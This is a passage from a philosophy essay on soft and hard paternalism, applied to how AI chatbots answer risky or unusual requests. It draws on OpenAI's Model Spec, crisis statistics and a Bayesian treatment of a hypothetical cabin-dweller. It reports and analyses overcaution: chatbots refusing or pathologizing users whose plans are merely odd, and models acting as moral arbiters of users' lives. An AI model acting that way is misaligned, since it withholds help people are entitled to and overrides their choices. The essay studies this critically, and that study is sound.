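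All three schemes involve deception, but Cholbi thinks they seem progressively worse because each controls more of who the son is and shows a deeper mistrust of him. Similarly, a soft paternalist at the damaged bridge helps a man who wants to live to carry out his own aims, while a hard paternalist overrules an aim the man has rationally chosen. Hard paternalism therefore needs a larger benefit to justify it, though Cholbi thinks a large enough benefit can.

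This ranking helps answer the collapse objection because relabelling a choice does not change its place in the ranking. When doctors overrule what Lucy values, they interfere with her power to choose her ends, whether or not they write "not voluntary" in her notes. But the ranking follows the difference between means and ends more closely than the difference between involuntary and voluntary choices. A soft paternalist who stops a man because grief has changed what he cares about also interferes with the man's ends. Cholbi's argument that soft paternalism is milder works best for cases like the bridge, where the only problem is a mistake about the means.

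Cholbi also considers the objection that some people's judgement is untrustworthy, so there is nothing wrong with mistrusting it. He answers that respect requires us to set aside much of our evidence about other people's failings, somewhat as a judge sets aside hearsay. This applies only to people above a minimal level of rational competence. Below that level, in his view, we should try to protect or restore people's agency instead of deferring to it. That answers Grill's question about adults, but it brings back a threshold and a jump, though a smaller one than Feinberg's, because a person's good still counts above Cholbi's threshold. The jump could still matter a great deal to an addict close to the threshold, and Cholbi admits that it can be hard to tell which side someone is on.

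### Whether a scale saves soft paternalism

Some philosophers would refuse to weigh a competent person's will against other considerations. Cholbi cites Daniel Groll, who thinks her will is "structurally decisive", meaning that it supersedes considerations such as her welfare instead of competing with them. Groll bases this on a right, which *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* describes as a competent adult's right to be the only person who acts solely, or overridingly, for his own good. The article denies that adults have this right. It would certainly be an odd right, since an aunt who leaves soup at her sick nephew's door acts only for his good and does him no wrong.

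If a soft paternalist uses a scale, whether her view survives depends on where a person's good stops counting. On Cholbi's view it never stops counting, so he allows some hard paternalism. In the simple gradual rule it stops counting when *v* reaches 1. This formally keeps the soft paternalist's promise to respect fully voluntary choices, but Feinberg thought that people hardly ever make them. With *G* at 1,000 and *F* at 2, anyone with a *v* below 0.998 would lose protection, which in practice means everyone.

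She could avoid this by reducing the weight of a person's good gradually to zero at a level of voluntariness that people actually reach. If that level is 0.9, she multiplies *G* by (0.9 − *v*)/0.9 for choices below it and by zero for choices above it, so the weight reaches zero without a jump. However large *G* becomes, others may not interfere with a choice above 0.9 for the person's own good. This is still soft paternalism, since others may stop a person only if her choice is not voluntary enough.

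She would have to give up part of Feinberg's rising standard, because the required level could never exceed 0.9, however great the harm. She would also have to measure *v* without lowering people's scores for their values, since the scale is only as neutral as the scores she places on it. And she would have to leave Tom alone if his decision scored 0.95. If she can't accept that, then however she adjusts the scale, she agrees with Arneson that a person's good can outweigh a voluntary choice.

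## AI systems that read unusual requests as signs of impaired choice

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that people increasingly bring hard decisions and long-term goals to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If the decision is dangerous, the chatbot has to respond, much as Dr Doe had to respond to Roe, and it usually has only a few typed sentences to judge from. It can help, help with a warning, or decline.

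Declining to help is milder than the interference Feinberg had in mind. Soft paternalism doesn't require any surgeon to remove a healthy leg, and likewise a company doesn't have to help with every risky plan. But the reason for declining still matters. If a chatbot tells a woman that she seems unwell when its only evidence is her strange plan, it has misjudged her in the way critics of soft paternalism expect.

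### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, though it says its released models do not yet fully do so. One of its aims is to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request runs against the user's best interests but should remain "respectful of the user's final decisions". The assistant pushes back for the user's own good, which is a hard paternalist's reason, but it only talks to her. Feinberg could hardly object to this, since he was happy for the state to keep confronting smokers with the medical facts.

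The rules about self-harm and mental illness go further, and include sample requests and replies. In one, a user who hasn't slept for two nights says she feels incredible and closer to universal truths. She asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow, to see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots". The recommended reply mentions her lack of sleep and suggests that she may be making a big decision impulsively. It encourages her to rest and talk to someone she trusts, and does not look up flights.

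This reply appeals only to impairment. It doesn't suggest that Iceland is a bad place to go, and the signs of mania would be the same if she wanted to fly to her sister's wedding. Feinberg, however, would have required more danger. He saw no reason to stop a drunkard from crossing a safe street, and a trip to Iceland is expensive but not especially dangerous. OpenAI may accept less danger because the user loses so little; she can find the flight herself in a few minutes.

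Another sample user hates how fat she is and asks how to starve herself without anyone noticing. The recommended reply is that this is "not a healthy or sustainable solution", which is a reason based on her own good. The reply doesn't appeal to impaired choice, though it could have, since an eating disorder may well lie behind her request.

The rule on suicide is the strictest. The assistant must not "encourage or enable self-harm", and no user or developer can override this. When someone who has lost his job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, the recommended reply offers support and doesn't say where to buy one. The request is alarming only because of the rest of the message. But the rule would also apply to a calm, well-informed person who had thought about suicide for years. That person could not win an exception by anything he typed, while Feinberg's Roe could at least try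 to convince a panel.

We can read this as hard paternalism, or as soft paternalism with a presumption that nobody can rebut. The second reading has some merit, since an assistant can't hold a hearing and anyone can claim to be calm. The company may also simply not want to take part in suicides, as a surgeon might not want to take part in an amputation. We can't tell from the reply which reading is right, because all three would justify it.

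OpenAI's approach to more ordinary dangers is closer to that of Mill's officer at the bridge. To guard against ignorance, the assistant should assume that a user who asks how to work a chainsaw is a beginner and point her to professional guidance. OpenAI also sets a threshold for speaking up. If a camera shows a cook walking away from a lit stove, the assistant should say nothing until there is black smoke.

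OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities and encourage teenagers to involve their parents. An August 2026 update mostly concerned false premises, the limits of what models can do, and teenagers' relationships with the assistant. The notes describe no change to the guidance on adults who show signs of mania or delusion. So the model can refuse to help a sixteen-year-old with a plan just because it is dangerous, but it is supposed to let adults make the final decision on most of their plans.

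A sample principle printed in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning models with a written specification, is more permissive. Where a request carries risks that the person may not have considered, the model should "make those risks clear and then respect their choice". The principle's two reasons against withholding help because someone supposedly can't handle it are that doing so is disrespectful and that the supposition is usually mistaken. But the supposition could be mistaken about most users and still be correct about the one who has not slept for two nights. Taken alone, the principle would have the assistant warn her and then find her a flight, which is closer to hard antipaternalism than to Feinberg's view.

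Anderson and colleagues propose letting users decide how much guidance they want. Providers would offer an opt-in mode designed to serve a user's long-term well-being instead of her approval of the next reply. In this mode, a chatbot would tell users things they do not want to hear, as good mentors and therapists do. A user who switches it on has consented to it, so she has little reason to complain when it criticises her plans. But she might have switched it on for career advice and be surprised when it comments on her hobbies.

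### How often users show signs of a crisis

The rule about mania assumes that the assistant can recognise it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that 0.07% of roughly 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people.

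OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially, because such rare events are hard to count. A footnote compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in the same share of messages. Even a highly accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the test catches 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy, then among a million people it will flag 99 who are sick and 9,999 who are not.

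OpenAI trains its models to respond to these signs. According to the release notes, it also uses a router to send sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing acute distress, to models that handle them better. Someone who was never in distress loses very little by being routed, since she still gets an answer.

OpenAI also tested the new version of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations related to mental health. Its automated graders scored the model as 92% compliant with the behaviour the company wanted, compared with 27% for the previous version. Psychiatrists and psychologists counted 39% fewer undesired mental health responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Their rate of agreement about which responses were desirable ranged from 71% to 77% across the mental health topics.

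These results are good news for users in a crisis, but we can learn little from them about users who only sound unusual, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and relevance to mental health. The post gives no separate figure for how often the model treats a healthy person with an odd plan as unwell. A company that measured only missed crises could improve its score by making the model quicker to treat any user as unwell.

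### A winter alone in a remote cabin

Suppose a woman called Ruth asks a chatbot how much food and firewood she needs to spend the winter, from November to April, alone in a cabin thirty miles from the nearest road. The plan is lawful and endangers only Ruth. It is also unusual, and many people would think it unwise, since a broken ankle or a blocked chimney could kill her.

So far the chatbot has no evidence about Ruth except the plan. The table gives some things she might add.

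| What Ruth adds | What it is evidence of | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| She wants no visitors until April | Nothing beyond the plan itself | Plan for no visitors |
| She has never camped in winter | Inexperience | Suggest a trial week close to a road |
| She will burn charcoal indoors and thinks this is safe with the door shut | A mistake about a material fact | Explain carbon monoxide poisoning |
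| Her brother will evict her if she doesn't go | Possible coercion | Ask whether she wants to go, and suggest where to get help |
| She hasn't slept for three nights and has never felt better | Possible mania | Encourage her to sleep and see someone before she buys anything |
| Her neighbours put thoughts in her head, and the cabin is out of their range | A delusion that is her reason for going | Avoid confirming the belief and encourage her to see a doctor |
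| She needs food only until January and has given away her dog | Possible suicidal intent | Ask about it and offer crisis support |
| She spent the last two winters there | Some evidence that the choice is in character | Get on with the firewood |

Most of the added details that count against Ruth would be just as worrying if she were planning a winter in Paris. The food is different because it is part of the plan, but it is worrying because it conflicts with her own aim. She means to come home in April, so she needs enough food to last the winter. The chatbot can notice this without having any opinion about solitude.

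The charcoal is the easiest case. Once Ruth understands the danger of carbon monoxide, her earlier mistake is no longer a reason to doubt her choice. A chatbot may be better than most policemen at this part of soft paternalism, because it is more likely to know how much ventilation a wood stove needs.

It is harder to tell whether grief has impaired a choice. If Ruth's husband died in the spring, she may want five months of silence because she is too depressed to care what happens to her, or because she has thought it over and needs the silence. We can again test an assistant by substituting a more admirable plan. If it would congratulate the same widow on an equally dangerous and lonely winter posting at an Antarctic weather station but expresses concern about the cabin, it is judging the plan rather than responding to her grief.

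*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how models respond to vulnerable users, treats vulnerability as arising in a situation rather than as a fixed trait. It describes a pattern in which someone compares herself unhappily with others, blames her distress on something she lacks, and looks for confirmation that getting it will help. Ruth would fit the pattern if she wrote, "All my friends have families and I have nothing, but I'd be happy in the cabin, wouldn't I?" The assistant would then have a good reason not to simply say yes, and might ask what she expects to be different in the cabin. But many people buy houses while unhappy and wanting reassurance, and being in that state does not make her unable to decide.

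The paper also criticises existing approaches to alignment for treating safety and autonomy as a binary choice and leaving the responses in between largely unspecified. Nearly all the responses in the table fall in between, because they slow Ruth down or give her information but leave her free to ignore them.

### The probability with a smaller share of impaired people

In the drug X example, 2% of the population was impaired and the request alone gave a 29% probability of impairment. Let us keep the same request rates (10% of impaired people and 0.5% of others), apply them to Ruth's plan and replace the 2% with OpenAI's 0.07%:

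(0.0007 × 0.10) / (0.0007 × 0.10 + 0.9993 × 0.005) ≈ 0.014, or about 1.4%.

For every impaired person who asks, about 71 unimpaired people ask. The independent check from the drug X example would help much less here. A person who failed it would have about a 10% chance of being impaired, compared with 77% when 2% of the people asking were impaired.

OpenAI's 0.07% is a rough stand-in for the share of people whose choices are impaired. It counts users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so it includes some false alarms and misses anyone who doesn't reveal the signs. It also leaves out most of Feinberg's list, including drunkenness, coercion and mistakes of fact. Adding the 0.15% with indicators of suicidal planning, and ignoring the overlap, would raise the starting share to 0.22% and the answer to 4.2%.

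On the other hand, people with psychosis can make some decisions well. The man who believed he was a world-famous doctor was competent to refuse an amputation. And if the method that produced the 0.07% counted strange plans as signs of mania, using that figure to assess a strange plan would count the strangeness twice. The real probability for Ruth could be well below 1.4% or well above it. The calculation still shows that even a request twenty times as common among impaired people is weak evidence of impairment when impairment is rare.

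Suppose Ruth also says she has not slept for three nights and has never felt better, a remark a hundred times as common among impaired people as among others. The remark alone would give a probability of impairment of about 6.5%, while the remark and the plan together give 58%. The plan is nearly worthless as evidence by itself, but it matters a good deal when combined with other evidence. This counts in favour of OpenAI's Iceland example, where no single sentence proves very much.

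As with the doctor's check, the 58% would be too high if healthy people who dream of spending winters alone in the forest were also more likely than accountants to stay up for three nights and write about it.

A low probability doesn't by itself mean that the assistant should help. With *p* at 1.4%, the formula for the bar favors refusing if leaving an impaired person alone is more than about 71 times as bad as wrongly refusing someone else. Death is surely more than 71 times as bad as an unhelpful reply, but the formula counts only the loss that refusing would prevent, and refusing to discuss firewood does not keep Ruth at home. She may go anyway, with less firewood. *Adaptive Capitulation* warns that overly restrictive responses lead people to disengage or find a way round them, and Ruth could get round a refusal by saying that her question is for a novel.

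Safety advice is easier to justify. An unimpaired Ruth wants to hear about satellite phones and carbon monoxide alarms, so telling her about them barely wrongs her. Suggesting that she see a therapist is a little worse. If the suggestion wrongs her by 0.2 when nothing is the matter and prevents a loss of 9 when something is, it is justified if the chance that something is the matter exceeds 0.2/9.2, or about 2.2%. On these invented figures, her plan alone does not justify suggesting a therapist, but the assistant should suggest one once she mentions the three nights.

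### What studies of model behaviour have found

The closest evidence on how models respond to people like Ruth concerns other kinds of request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the language that models use when they refuse harmful requests. Some refusals "pathologize" the user by treating a harmful intention as evidence of psychological abnormality or moral deficiency. The paper argues against judgmental language towards people who ask about self-harm, because they may already feel ashamed and clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude.

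So models do sometimes treat what a person wants as a sign that something is wrong with her. But a wish to hurt oneself or someone else may be better evidence of a disturbed state of mind than a wish for solitude. The finding does not show that models do the same when a request is lawful and merely strange.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, found a related problem among users who were not refused anything. In one pattern, the AI acted as a moral arbiter of people's spending, dating, careers, gaming and drug use. It told them what they "should" and "must" do without bringing them back to their own values. Users asked for its permission, and when it described their behaviour as pathological or virtuous, they accepted this with replies like "you're right" and "I'll do it". Some of these conversations lasted more than 200 exchanges.

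This weakens one of the safeguards in Feinberg's account. His Roe argues back, which gives a panel a dispute to investigate, and an official who misjudges a patient hears about it when the patient is angry. But if Ruth's chatbot describes her wish for solitude as a symptom and she agrees, her agreement will look like confirmation, though it may only show that she trusts the chatbot.

Researchers could test directly whether a model infers impairment from oddness by writing pairs of conversations that differ only in how common the plan is, keeping the user, the danger and the amount of preparation the same. Ruth's winter in the cabin might be paired with a season of motorcycle racing that carried an equal risk of death. Half the pairs would also include an independent sign of impairment, such as the three nights without sleep. A model that relied on this sign would respond differently when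 it was present, and would treat the two plans much the same when it was absent. If the model recommended a therapist to Ruth but not to the racer when neither showed the sign, it would be relying on oddness more than the evidence allows, unless the researchers had data showing that impaired people are more likely to choose a winter in a cabin. They would also need to vary how admirable the plan is, since a model might accept strange plans as long as they sounded noble.

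### One assistant and millions of users

There are good reasons to keep a chatbot from judging anyone's state of mind. It can't telephone Ruth's sister or see that Ruth's hands are shaking. Even a hospital doctor who has only just met a patient can come back in the morning, but a chatbot can't. The judge in C's case had medical records, two daughters and three psychiatrists to help him, and he still found the case finely balanced.

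A model also repeats the same mistake with many users. A pharmacist who thinks that only disturbed people want to live alone will misjudge a few customers in one town, and the next pharmacist may disagree with him. Suppose that one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users asked for help with a winter like Ruth's. If 1.4% of those 8,000 people were impaired, that would be about 110. A model that treated the plan as a symptom would give the same wrong answer to nearly all of the other 7,900. They could try another company's chatbot, but it may well have learned from similar text.

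Yet a mistake that one model repeats everywhere is also easier to find and correct than thousands of separate mistakes. Spencer and colleagues trained hospital staff to record capacity assessments properly, but the improvement had vanished five months later. A developer who finds that its model wrongly treats hermits' requests as signs of impaired choice can retrain it once and test every later version for the same error.

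The strongest reason for letting the chatbot take account of signs of impairment is that nobody else may be there to notice them. A man who has told no one about his plans might describe them to a chatbot, and if it just answers his question about rope, he may have no other chance of being stopped. OpenAI's figures suggest that a great many people write to ChatGPT in a similar state every week. The chatbot may also have more information than a stranger would. If it keeps a record of past conversations, that record might show that Ruth first mentioned the cabin two years ago, or that she had never mentioned it before last night.

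These considerations favour a chatbot that looks for signs of impairment and tells the user what they are, but treats the oddness of a plan as very weak evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that people need to understand how and why AI is treating them as it does, so that they can question it. OpenAI's rules forbid the assistant to offer a diagnosis, which is sensible because it can't examine anyone, but it can still name the facts behind its concern, as the recommended reply in the Iceland example does by mentioning the lack of sleep. If Ruth gets a similar reply, she can answer that she works nights and slept all afternoon, which gives the assistant a reason to change its response. If the assistant can name only the cabin, she has no mistake to correct and can change its response only by wanting something else.
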